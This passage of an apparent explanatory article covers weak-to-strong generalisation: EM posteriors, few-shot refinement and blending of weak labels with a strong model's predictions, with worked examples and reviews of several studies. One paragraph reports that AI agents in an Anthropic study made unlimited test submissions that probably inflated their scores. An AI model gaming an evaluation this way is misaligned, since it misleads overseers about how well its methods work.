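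Constraining the supervisor to be better than chance prevents this, but it doesn't correct the prompt. In this example, the best remaining fit treats the weak labels as pure noise, so the posteriors stay at 0.90 and 0.20.

### Updating the prior by retraining

The prior can also improve between rounds. Once the student has trained on the posteriors, its predictions can replace the prompted ones in the next estimate of the error rates.

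*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) applies this idea to images that each have one label from one of many crowdworkers. Ordinary EM fails here because it starts by treating the labels as the truth, and with one label per image, every worker's estimated error rate is then zero. The paper's method instead trains a classifier on all the labels, then estimates each worker's error rates by comparing the worker's labels with the classifier's predictions. If some workers are always right and others answer at random, the classifier agrees more often with the reliable ones. The method then uses the error rates to compute new posteriors and trains the classifier again. Two rounds were enough for substantial gains.

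On CIFAR-10 images with 100 simulated workers, the method nearly matched training that used the workers' true error rates. The gain was smaller with real annotations of everyday photographs, where each image had about nine labels. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, was 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with ordinary EM and 0.451 with the new method. Training on true labels gave 0.512.

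The method needs a classifier that fits the correct labels well and the wrong ones poorly. That is plausible when many workers make unrelated mistakes. But a weak supervisor is a single source with systematic mistakes, and students copy a fair number of them. Each copied mistake counts as agreement in the next round, so the method overestimates the supervisor's accuracy. If the student reproduced every weak label, the supervisor would look perfect, as in ordinary EM.

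Raykar and colleagues, who trained a classifier while estimating the error rates, note that EM is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best. They suggest restarting EM from several initial guesses.

### EM Posterior in the Anthropic study

The EM Posterior method in Wen and colleagues' study applies this approach to a language model. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, developed it along with several other methods. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, chose the better of two chat responses. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences, and the test data also included comparisons from two other benchmarks.

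EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78. Two of the researchers had tuned four earlier methods, the best of which reached 0.23. Those methods were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without a supervisor, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

EM Posterior has these steps:

1. Form the prior from the frozen student's margins, log *p*(A) − log *p*(B), under several templates and in both response orders, so that a preference for one position partly cancels.
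2. For each comparison, compute the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the weak label agrees with them.
3. Fit two formulas that turn these features into the supervisor's error rates for that comparison, choosing the values that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. Compute posteriors with Bayes' rule, then adjust their temperature so that confident ones become sharper and uncertain ones softer.
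5. Fine-tune the student on the posteriors, re-estimate the error rates with its new predictions, and recompute the posteriors. Do this twice.

At test time, the student answers by itself, without the supervisor or the estimated error rates.

Step 3 is the main difference from classical EM, which uses the same error rates for every question. Suppose the prompted probability that A is better is 0.80, and the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time on comparisons like this one, the posterior for A is 0.17. If it is right only 55% of the time, the posterior is 0.77. With a single average error rate, both cases would get the same posterior.

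However, the features reveal the weak label, since it follows from which response the prompt favours and whether the supervisor agrees. The fitted formulas can therefore predict a weak label partly from itself instead of from the true answer, so the result isn't a strict application of Bayes' rule. It may still be useful for finding doubtful labels.

The prompted prior's contribution to the 0.78 is also unclear, because Wen and colleagues report one overall score for a method that combines several templates, variable error rates, temperature adjustment and retraining. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.68 without using the student's predictions. It trained the student first on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then on all the examples. The agents' unlimited test submissions probably inflated both scores.

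### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas from the chat data to checking maths solutions and computer code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that one idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

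Wen and colleagues explain that the idea that failed relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. They don't name the idea, and it may not have been EM Posterior, because the Anthropic summary describes the two ideas as the highest-scoring ones and at least two results in the study, 0.97 and 0.93, were above EM Posterior's 0.78. The failure is still relevant to EM Posterior, which takes its prior from zero-shot predictions and would presumably do worse if they were poor.

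EM Posterior gained only half a point, within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the method tested, and it was only one of the agents' better methods. Anthropic, however, calls the method tested their most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the "winning method" failed in production.

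The model's weak preferences between "A" and "B" could have caused the failure. If the prompted prediction for A is 0.55 and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time chooses B, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.34 for A. If all the prompted predictions are this close to 0.5, the posterior is always higher for the supervisor's answer, so the student effectively trains on the weak labels.

Weak preferences also make the supervisor's error rates harder to estimate. If the prompted predictions are 0.45 on half of the comparisons and 0.55 on the rest, the same supervisor would choose A in 48% of the first group and 52% of the second. With 1,000 comparisons in each group, the standard error of that four-point difference is about two points, so the estimated error rates would be very imprecise.

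Weak preferences can still be informative. If a model favours the right response 80% of the time but never gives it a probability above 0.55, its probabilities are too cautious, and sharpening them would give the prior more influence. If it is right only 55% of the time, sharpening would add false confidence. Wen and colleagues don't report how often Sonnet 4's prompted preferences were right, so it is unclear which case applies. They hadn't tried richer methods, such as letting the model reason before it chooses or comparing the probabilities it assigns to longer continuations instead of a single letter.

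## What if the student sees weak labels in its prompt before relabelling?

A few-shot prompt often gets better answers than a zero-shot one, because the examples show the task and how to answer. Without true labels, the labels in those examples have to come from the weak supervisor, so the prompt includes some of the supervisor's mistakes. The strong model's prediction is then no longer independent of the weak labels, so combining the two with Bayes' rule would count part of the supervisor's evidence twice.

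Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the prompt contains five of its labels. If its mistakes are independent, about 17% of such prompts contain no wrong labels and about 16% contain three or more.

For their few-shot comparison, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in each prompt. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, and it rose with the quality of the supervisor. Small students did poorly, but the largest did at least as well as with naive fine-tuning. Five weak labels were therefore about as useful to the largest students as a whole training set, probably because those models could already do the tasks and mainly needed to know which one to do.

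### Relabelling the training set

Burns and colleagues used these few-shot predictions as final answers. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, used them as training labels instead, in a method called refinement:

1. Take a few weakly labelled examples from the training set.
2. Put them in a prompt, followed by one of the remaining questions.
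3. Draw an answer from the strong model and keep it as the new label.
4. Do this for all the remaining questions, then fine-tune the strong model on the new labels.

The new label comes entirely from the strong model, so the mixing weight is 1 and the question's own weak label has no effect. As written, the procedure also picks the prompt's examples once and reuses them for every question, so a few weak labels influence the whole training set and the rest go unused.

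The main experiment taught a model to talk like a pirate. Four small models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and a small Gemma model) were told to sound like a pirate and answered 100 questions. They managed the style but got facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon named John Wayne, in pirate style. GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted with other pirate answers, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

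The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as the student, averaged over the four supervisors. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on 100-question versions of two benchmarks.

| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, five examples per prompt | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak answers, passed on through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
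| One weak and one strong answer per question | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to blending. Somerstep and colleagues could not use a custom loss on OpenAI's models, so instead of the confidence loss, they trained on two answers to every question, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. This amounts to a fixed blend of whole answers with α = 0.5. The blend preserved most of the content but lost much of the style, presumably because half of the training answers were not in the pirate style.

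Refinement did better here because the supervisor's style is easy to separate from its factual errors, so the strong model can copy the pirate talk and supply its own facts. A yes-or-no label doesn't separate the task from the supervisor's mistakes, because the same word conveys both.

### Correcting one answer at a time

In a variant called ask-to-improve, researchers show the strong model the weak answer to a single question and ask for a better one. Somerstep and colleagues tested it on biographies of women in 52 male-dominated jobs, after adding factual errors to the biographies. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.76 out of 10 for accuracy before fine-tuning, 6.81 after training on the corrupted biographies and 8.77 after training on the improved ones.

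Some errors survived. One corrupted biography described the engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist and replaced her part in the return of Apollo 13 with the rescue of an invented ship, *Arctic Explorer 13*. The improved version restored her profession but kept the ship. The risk of putting the weak answer itself in the prompt is that the strong model may correct only the errors it recognises and build on the rest.

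In another variant, the strong model reads several weak answers and summarises their style in one sentence. It then answers new questions with only that sentence in the prompt, so it is unlikely to copy a particular factual error from the weak answers. In the pirate experiment, this also improved the style. For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent would be to infer the labelling rule from the examples, but a systematic mistake could easily become part of the rule.

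### Refinement on maths problems

For maths, the supervisors were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and the Gemma model, each first fine-tuned on correct solutions. The prompts contained three weakly labelled examples for GSM8K and two for MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the student, training on refined solutions improved the model, while training directly on the weak solutions did not improve it and often made it substantially worse. With GPT-4o-mini, refinement still beat training on the weak solutions but improved only slightly on the untrained model. The baselines did not include a student trained on its own zero-shot solutions, so it is unclear how much the weak examples contributed to either result.

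Somerstep and colleagues count weak-to-strong generalisation as successful only if the student beats the untrained strong model. This test is stricter than a positive PGR, which only requires the student to beat the supervisor. It is also more useful for blending, because a developer who already has a good prompted model gains nothing from weak labels that make it worse.

### Why a few flawed examples might be enough

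The theory behind refinement treats the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering, such as talking like a pirate. The examples in the prompt change how much weight each concept gets. If π<sub>k</sub> is the initial weight of concept *k*, and the prompt shows questions *x*<sub>j</sub> with weak labels *w*<sub>j</sub>, the new weight is

$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j P(w_j \mid x_j, k)}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j P(w_j \mid x_j, m)}$$

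The model in effect uses Bayes' rule to infer the task from the weak labels, then answers from its own knowledge. The labels therefore don't need to be correct, as long as they point to the right task.

Somerstep and colleagues prove a version of this for numerical answers, where each concept is a linear function of the question. With *n* examples in the prompt, the error from wrong concepts shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of

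$$e^{-\rho n}, \qquad \rho = \frac{c^2}{36\,\sigma^2}$$

Here *c*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the supervisor's version of the task matches the true one, and σ is the size of the random noise. Halving *c* quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

The proof assumes that the supervisor's version of the task has no overlap with any wrong concept. Under this assumption, the supervisor's mistakes can make the right task harder to recognise, but they can't make the examples look like a different task. This is a strong assumption if the supervisor makes systematic errors.

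### A mistake that the examples share

Suppose a strong model has to judge whether statements are true. Two concepts fit the prompt, "this is true" and "most people believe this", and the model gives them initial weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Whichever concept is the intended one, the model expects 80% of the weak labels to match it. The weak supervisor tends to answer "yes" to popular misconceptions.

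The prompt contains five examples, three of which are misconceptions labelled "yes". The two concepts agree about the other two, so those don't change the weights. Each mislabelled misconception is four times as likely (0.8/0.2) under "most people believe this" as under the other concept. Three of them multiply the odds of "most people believe this" by 64, from 1:4 to 16:1, which is a weight of 0.94.

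For a new misconception, the probability of "yes" is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.76, whereas it would have been 0.32 with a zero-shot prompt. Refinement has replaced a correct answer with the supervisor's mistake, and the student then trains on that mistake.

Weak labels in the prompt also distort a blend. If the weak label for the new question is 0.60, averaging it equally with the zero-shot prediction gives 0.46, which is still a "no". Averaging it equally with the few-shot prediction gives 0.68, a "yes". The weak label and the few-shot prediction agree only because the weak labels in the prompt influenced the prediction.

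More examples from the same supervisor would make this worse. With twenty, and the same proportion of mistakes, the model would be practically certain of the wrong concept. But if the supervisor had mislabelled only one of the three misconceptions, the weight on "this is true" would have risen to 0.94, and the probability of "yes" for the new misconception would have been 0.24. So refinement can remove occasional mistakes but tends to reinforce a mistake that most of the relevant examples share.

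### What theory rules out

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep et al., 2025) uses a more general version of the same theoretical model. The existing strong model and its ideal fine-tuned version have the same concepts and answer equally well under each one, differing only in how often they use each concept. The weak supervisor uses the concepts in the right proportions but makes errors when answering under them. A training method succeeds if its student's answers converge to the ideal model's as the amount of data grows.

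The paper models weak training as fitting the weak labels while staying close to the strong model's original answers. The proof combines these two goals into a single target, a fixed linear blend of the weak labels and the original answers. Random noise in the blend averages out with more data, but bias does not. Suppose the right answer to a type of question is 10, the strong model's answers average 8 and the weak labels average 11. The two biases cancel at α = 1/3, which puts a third of the weight on the strong model's answers. But finding that weight requires knowing the biases, and the same weight would be wrong for questions with different biases.

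Refinement stays biased because the strong model may infer the wrong concept. Write *q*<sub>m</sub> for the share of questions that call for concept *m*. The share of refined labels that follow concept *k* is then

$$\hat q_k = \sum_m q_m\,P(\text{model infers } k \mid \text{true concept is } m)$$

If every answer should sound like a pirate but the model picks up the style only 90% of the time, 10% of the new labels will be in its ordinary voice. Relabelling more questions doesn't change that proportion, so the student learns the same mixture.

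This is consistent with the earlier proof that the error from wrong concepts vanishes. The 2024 result lets the number of examples in each prompt increase, while the 2025 result keeps it fixed and increases the number of questions. Longer prompts would therefore help, provided the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble another concept. The experiments described above used only two to five examples per prompt.

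*Limitations of refinement methods* also reports that, on GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with refined solutions than with weak ones, but worse than with solutions written by GPT-4o. The gap between refined and GPT-4o solutions doesn't measure refinement's bias alone, since GPT-4o is also better at maths.

### A better procedure, in principle

The paper proposes a method that would converge on the right answers:

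1. Separate the strong model's original answers into concepts.
2. Separate the weak supervisor's answers in the same way, and estimate how often it uses each concept.
3. Match each of the supervisor's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's answers under each concept with the supervisor's proportions.

When the student sees weak labels in its prompt before relabelling, the supervisor determines only which concepts the student should use, and the student supplies the content. This avoids averaging their answers, and the student doesn't have to guess the concept from a short prompt.

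The first two steps are the problem because they require the answers under each concept to have a known mathematical form and only one set of concepts to fit the data. For one standard model of text, the proof assumes that every hidden state can produce a word that no other state can. The supervisor's version of each concept must also be closer to the correct match than to any other. The paper describes the procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

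A simplified version did work on a persona task with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers assumed that each of the model's original answers was written in either a desirable or an undesirable persona. They grouped the answers with a standard clustering algorithm and fine-tuned the model on the group closest to the weak answers. The student learned the desirable persona without losing accuracy. Refinement also kept the accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. However, two personas are much easier to separate than two ways of judging a statement. If the strong model's answers are just "yes" and "no", clustering the answers alone would only separate the "yes" answers from the "no" answers.

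### How far do models follow wrong labels?

The worked example assumes that the strong model updates on the examples in its prompt by Bayes' rule. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels suggest that real models do follow them, though not always as Bayes' rule would predict.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reversed or rotated the labels of every example in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy over eight datasets was 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled ones and 52.8% with eight wrongly labelled ones. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the three figures were 90.4%, 92.5% and 47.4%. A single wrongly labelled example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks, so most of the drop came from adding more of them.

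A model can still learn something about a task from wrong labels. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the model was right 40.6% of the time without examples in its prompt. Eight correctly labelled examples raised this to 78.4%, and eight wrongly labelled examples raised it to 71.6%. A few-shot prompt with poor labels may therefore be better than a zero-shot prompt that the model misunderstands.

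The pattern among the wrong labels seems to matter more than their number. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced an earlier finding that random labels in a prompt barely reduce accuracy, then tested prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. When every label was "cat", six pretrained models correctly identified at most 12% of dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

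On yes-or-no questions, a short prompt can easily contain examples with only one label, which affects refinement. If both labels are equally common, two randomly chosen examples share a label half the time, and five all share one about 6% of the time. Including examples of each label avoids this problem, although some of the labels may still be wrong.

Liu also questions the Bayesian explanation of how models use examples. When the labels were a mix of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative, and that the models were restricting their answers to the labels shown. The argument isn't conclusive, because a Bayesian learner might infer that the task is to answer with one of those words. But if Liu is right, the proofs about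 refinement describe an idealized version of the inference that models perform.

In one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers still represented the correct answer almost perfectly when every label in the prompt was "cat", but later layers overrode it. A poor few-shot prediction therefore doesn't always mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

These tests are harsher than ordinary weak supervision, in which most labels are usually right. They also used models of at most 12 billion parameters, and larger models may not resist wrong labels any better. As Krishna Kumar notes, a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues found that large models could learn to apply reversed labels, while smaller ones could not. This ability helps when the examples define a new task, but it would also help a strong student copy its supervisor's systematic mistakes.

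Correct labels don't guarantee a good prompt. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) changed the text of examples while keeping them valid, and accuracy on sentiment, logic and maths questions could still fall substantially, particularly for smaller models and harder tasks. So removing every wrong label from a refinement prompt might still leave examples that make the new labels worse.

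## When does blending remove the supervisor's errors?

In a set of 1,000 yes-or-no training questions, the weak supervisor might label 700 correctly, while the strong model's prompted answers are right on 800. Blending can fix a label only where the supervisor is wrong and the prompted answer is right, and it can only make the label worse where the supervisor is right and the prompted answer is wrong.

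The two accuracies don't determine how many questions both sources get wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 30% × 20% = 6% of the questions, or 60 out of 1,000. If they share most of their mistakes, both might be wrong on 180.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 680 |
| Only the prompted answer right | 240 | 120 |
| Only the supervisor right | 140 | 20 |
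| Both wrong | 60 | 180 |
| Correct labels if the prompted answer always wins | 800 | 800 |
| Correct labels with perfect selection | 940 | 820 |

Always overruling the supervisor gains 100 correct labels in both cases (240 − 140 and 120 − 20), because the gain equals the difference in accuracy however the errors overlap. But this is the same as training on the prompted answers alone. Selective blending is therefore worthwhile only if it yields more than 800 correct labels. It can yield at most 940 in the first case and 820 in the second, because it can't produce a right answer when both sources are wrong.

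Getting close to that limit requires a signal, usually confidence, that separates the labels worth changing from those worth keeping. Suppose a confidence rule replaces the weak label with the prompted answer in three quarters of the disagreements where the prompted answer is right and one quarter of those where it is wrong. With independent errors, the rule fixes 180 labels and spoils 35, for a total of 845 correct. With mostly shared errors, it fixes 90 and spoils 5, for a total of 785, which is worse than always overruling the weak label. The rule separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases. But in the second case there are only 20 good labels to protect, so compared with always overruling, the rule saves 15 labels and misses 30 fixes.

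If confidence were unrelated to which source was right, the rule would in effect choose at random which disagreements to resolve in favor of the prompted answer. Choosing half of them would gain 50 correct labels in either case, half the gain from choosing all of them.

### How many errors do real models share?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the overlap between two models' mistakes exceeds chance. For hard yes-or-no answers, their measure is

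$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

"Observed" is the share of questions that the models both get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if models with these accuracies made independent errors. In the example above, the expected share is 0.62. When the errors are independent, the observed share is also 0.62, so κ is 0. When the errors are mostly shared, the observed share is 0.86 and κ is 0.63.

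They then used the confidence loss to train students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. Students gained more from training when their initial errors overlapped less with their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between overlap and gain). Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and initial student, it weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. They also caution that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. In Liu and colleagues' theory for images with misleading backgrounds, the student's gain also grows as the student and supervisor become less similar.

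The same experiments give a rough idea of what perfect selection could achieve. On average, the strong model was 75.1% accurate before training, its supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5%, and the same strong model fine-tuned on true labels 86.3%. Either the supervisor or the model trained on true labels was right on 89.2% of the questions, so a perfect choice between them would have added about 3 points to what true labels achieve. Both were wrong on the other 10.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 3%, although part of the excess probably comes from some tasks being harder for every model.

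Goel and colleagues also found that the trained student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on true labels got right. On the much rarer questions where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. So the student corrected most of the mistakes that it had the knowledge to correct, and it learned some things from the supervisor that training on true labels had not brought out.

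In a comparison of 130 language models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The comparison was between models of similar ability from different developers, so it doesn't show that the mistakes of a weak supervisor and a strong student will overlap more in future. If they do, blending will be able to correct fewer of the supervisor's errors.

### The student can correct some of the remaining errors

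After blending improves the labels, the student still has to learn from them. In the example, if the prompted answer always replaces the weak label, 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Whether the student copies those mistakes depends on which questions they affect.

For example, suppose the questions fall into ten groups of 100 similar ones, and all the questions in a group have the same true answer. The student can't tell the questions in a group apart, so it gives them all the group's most common label. If every group has 20 wrong labels, the student gets all 1,000 questions right. If two groups are entirely mislabelled, it gets 800 right. If three groups have 60 wrong labels each and a fourth has 20, it gets only 700 right, fewer than the 800 that were labelled correctly.

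How much correcting a label helps therefore depends on which group the label is in. If a group has 60 wrong labels, correcting 11 leaves 49, and the student gets the whole group right. The same number of corrections in a group with 20 wrong labels changes none of the student's answers.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues similarly that, when combining several weak supervisors, the best weights depend on the part of each supervisor's error that the student inherits. For one idealised kind of student, weights computed from the supervisors' full errors can be worse than the best weights by an arbitrarily large factor.

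### Correctly labelled neighbours

Real questions don't come in neat groups. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) replaces the groups with neighbourhoods. A text's neighbours might be its paraphrases, for example. Informally, the student corrects a wrong label when the example has enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student treats the example and its neighbours alike.

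For the formal condition, take all the questions whose true answer is "yes". Let *G* be the ones the supervisor labels correctly and *B* the ones it mislabels. For a set *U* of questions in *G*, let *N*(*U*) be all their neighbours. The condition, called expansion, is that every sufficiently large *U* satisfies

$$P(N(U)\mid B) > c\,P(U\mid G)$$

for some positive number *c*. So if *U* contains half of the correctly labelled questions, its neighbours must include more than *c* times half of the mislabelled ones. This has to hold only for sets that the student could answer both correctly and consistently, where "consistently" means that it gives each question and its neighbours the same answer.

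Suppose *c* = 0.8 and the student answers 95% of *G* correctly and consistently. The neighbours of those questions make up more than 76% of *B*. The student correctly answers "yes" to these neighbours too, so it corrects more than 76% of the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor mislabels 30% of the questions in *G* and *B* combined, the student is right on at least 89% of them.

That calculation uses the student's accuracy on *G*, which nobody can observe without true labels. The theorem that Lang and colleagues prove uses *d*, the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels. If the supervisor's error rate is ε, below one half, and the student is always consistent, then

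$$\text{student error} \le d + \varepsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

as long as *d* is not too large. With ε = 0.30, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.26, the student's error is at most 0.20. A fuller version adds an allowance for questions on which the student is inconsistent, and another covers students that agree with most of a question's neighbours instead of all of them.

A student that copied every weak label would have *d* = 0 and the supervisor's full error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a student would be inconsistent, giving different answers to many neighbouring questions. A consistent student does better than its supervisor only because it cannot fit the wrong labels without also getting some of the right ones wrong.

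Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counted words could reproduce this rule exactly by ignoring the other words. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treated paraphrases of a review as its neighbours.

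| True answer | Estimated *c* | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. However, this result comes from a single dataset, and the search used to estimate *c* may miss the worst sets. The researchers also needed true labels to know which reviews the supervisor had mislabelled.

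In this theory, blending would help by moving questions from *B* to *G*, which gives the remaining mislabelled questions more correctly labelled neighbours. It would help least with questions that both sources get wrong in every phrasing, such as one about a popular misconception. All the paraphrases would then have the same wrong label, so the labels would give the student no evidence against it.

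### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters. Their linear classifiers overcame random errors but not the errors of a supervisor they could reproduce exactly. In a further experiment on their language tasks, they started from the true labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. They chose which ones to flip in five ways:

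- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on the questions that this model got right with the most confidence

The students' results varied greatly, although these labels were all equally accurate. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training. Those trained on the weak model's own labels often improved at first and then started to learn its mistakes, though less so with the confidence loss. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the flipped labels were on the longest questions.

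The neighbourhood theory offers an explanation. A paraphrase of a long question is usually long too, so if the longest questions have wrong labels, most of their neighbours do as well. Random flips leave most of a question's neighbours correctly labelled.

The two kinds of flip based on confidence suggest where a prompted blend would help. If the true answer is "yes" and the weak label is a hard "no", a linear blend with α = 0.6 gives 0.57 when the prompted prediction is 0.95, and 0.33 when it is 0.55. The blend would correct the label in the first case but not the second. So blending should work well when the supervisor errs on questions the strong model is sure about, and poorly when it errs on questions that are also hard for the strong model. This assumes that a prompt brings out roughly the same knowledge as training on true labels, which the experiment didn't test.

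The confidence loss can help even when the supervisor's errors are trivial to imitate. It helped on some of the tasks that stated the supervisor's verdict in every question, but on average the benefit was small and unreliable.

Supervisors often do well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. To see whether correct labels on the easy ones can make up for wrong labels on the rest, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only. On the hardest puzzles, the models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. But on language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often performed well. At least in chess, then, the second stage can't be relied on to correct the errors on hard examples, so more of the blended labels on those examples would have to be right to begin with.

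### What is the best mixing weight in theory?

Li and colleagues derived a formula for the best weight when blending noisy image tags, but it assumes that the two sources' errors are independent. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) gives a formula that allows for shared errors in self-distillation, where one model trains on the given labels and a second model of the same kind then trains on a mixture of those labels and the first model's predictions. The formula is for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

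In ridge regression, mixing the targets has exactly the same effect as mixing the predictions of two models, one trained on the given labels and one trained only on the first model's predictions. The weight on the second model that gives the lowest squared error is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{R - C}{D}$$

*R* is the first model's average squared error, *C* is the average product of the two models' errors, and *D* is the average squared difference between their predictions. The result holds for any kind of noise, provided the two models' predictions differ.

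The formula is the solution to a simple minimisation problem, so it also applies to a blend of weak labels and prompted predictions. The weak labels then take the place of the first model and the prompted predictions take the place of the second. If the errors are independent in the sense that *C* = 0, it reduces to the formula of Li and colleagues. For hard yes-or-no answers, *R* is the supervisor's error rate, *C* is the share of questions that both get wrong, and *D* is the share on which they disagree. The best weight is then

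$$\alpha^* = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{fixed} + \text{spoiled}}$$

where "fixed" and "spoiled" count the labels that change for the better and for the worse if the prompted answer always wins. In the opening example, this is 240/380, or 0.63, with independent errors and 120/140, or 0.86, with mostly shared ones. The blended target's squared error is 0.148 in the first case and 0.197 in the second, compared with 0.200 for the prompted answers alone. So when most errors are shared, even the best fixed weight achieves almost nothing.

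Both weights are above 0.5, so the target favours the prompted answer in every disagreement, and the blend fixes no more labels than the prompted answers alone would. It improves on them only by being less confident when the two sources disagree, where a target of 0.63 matches how often the prompted answer is right. This lower confidence can help in the second stage of correction, because disputed labels then influence the student less than labels on which both sources agree.

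The formula applies to the targets, but not necessarily to the student trained on them. A fine-tuned language model's predictions are not a linear function of its training labels, so the weight that minimises the targets' squared error may not give the most accurate student.

Another finding about self-distillation is harder to apply to blending. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* shows that in linear regression, the best weight on the first model's predictions can exceed 1 when the labels are very noisy. Weights above 1 also worked best on several datasets in the paper's image experiments, where 30% or 50% of the labels were wrong.

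A weight above 1 on the prediction subtracts part of the given label, which makes sense if the first model has learned some of that label's noise. Suppose the true value is 10, the noisy label is 14, and a model trained on such labels predicts 11, which retains a quarter of the error. A weight of 4/3 on the prediction and −1/3 on the label gives exactly 10. A prompted model makes its predictions without the labels, so they contain none of the labels' random noise, and there is nothing to subtract. With hard yes-or-no answers, the formula can't give a weight above 1. It could give one for soft predictions that err in the same direction as the weak labels but by less.

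Li and colleagues argue that when a model learns only from noisy labels, its predictions during training are so closely correlated with those labels that blending the two changes little. In the formula, both *R* − *C* and *D* approach zero as the predictions approach the labels. Once the predictions and labels are identical, the blended target is the same at every weight.

Even so, a student can correct errors without outside information under the right conditions. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* also analyses yes-or-no classification in which a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. For one strength of regularisation, it proves that the student corrects the first model's errors at flip rates between 37.5% and 46.1%. At 40%, the first model copies the flipped labels and is right only 60% of the time, while a student trained only on the first model's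 soft predictions gets everything right. The student succeeds because the first model is less confident about the flipped examples than about the others. At low flip rates, the first model already gets everything right, and at very high ones, neither model corrects the errors.

The proof assumes that examples are equally similar if they share a true answer and not similar at all otherwise. Every mislabelled example therefore has every correctly labelled example with the same true answer as a neighbour. A weak supervisor's mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of question, so conditions are unlikely to be this favourable. A prompted model that doesn't share those mistakes can still correct them, because its answers don't depend on how the wrong labels are distributed.

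## When does training reinforce the biases of the prompt?

Some of a prompted model's mistakes come from the prompt and have nothing to do with the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and had it classify others. The model was right 88.5% of the time when the negative example came first, but only 51.3% of the time, close to guessing, when the positive one came first. Blending the second set of predictions with weak labels would train the student on errors caused by the order of the examples.

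### Which answers a prompt favours

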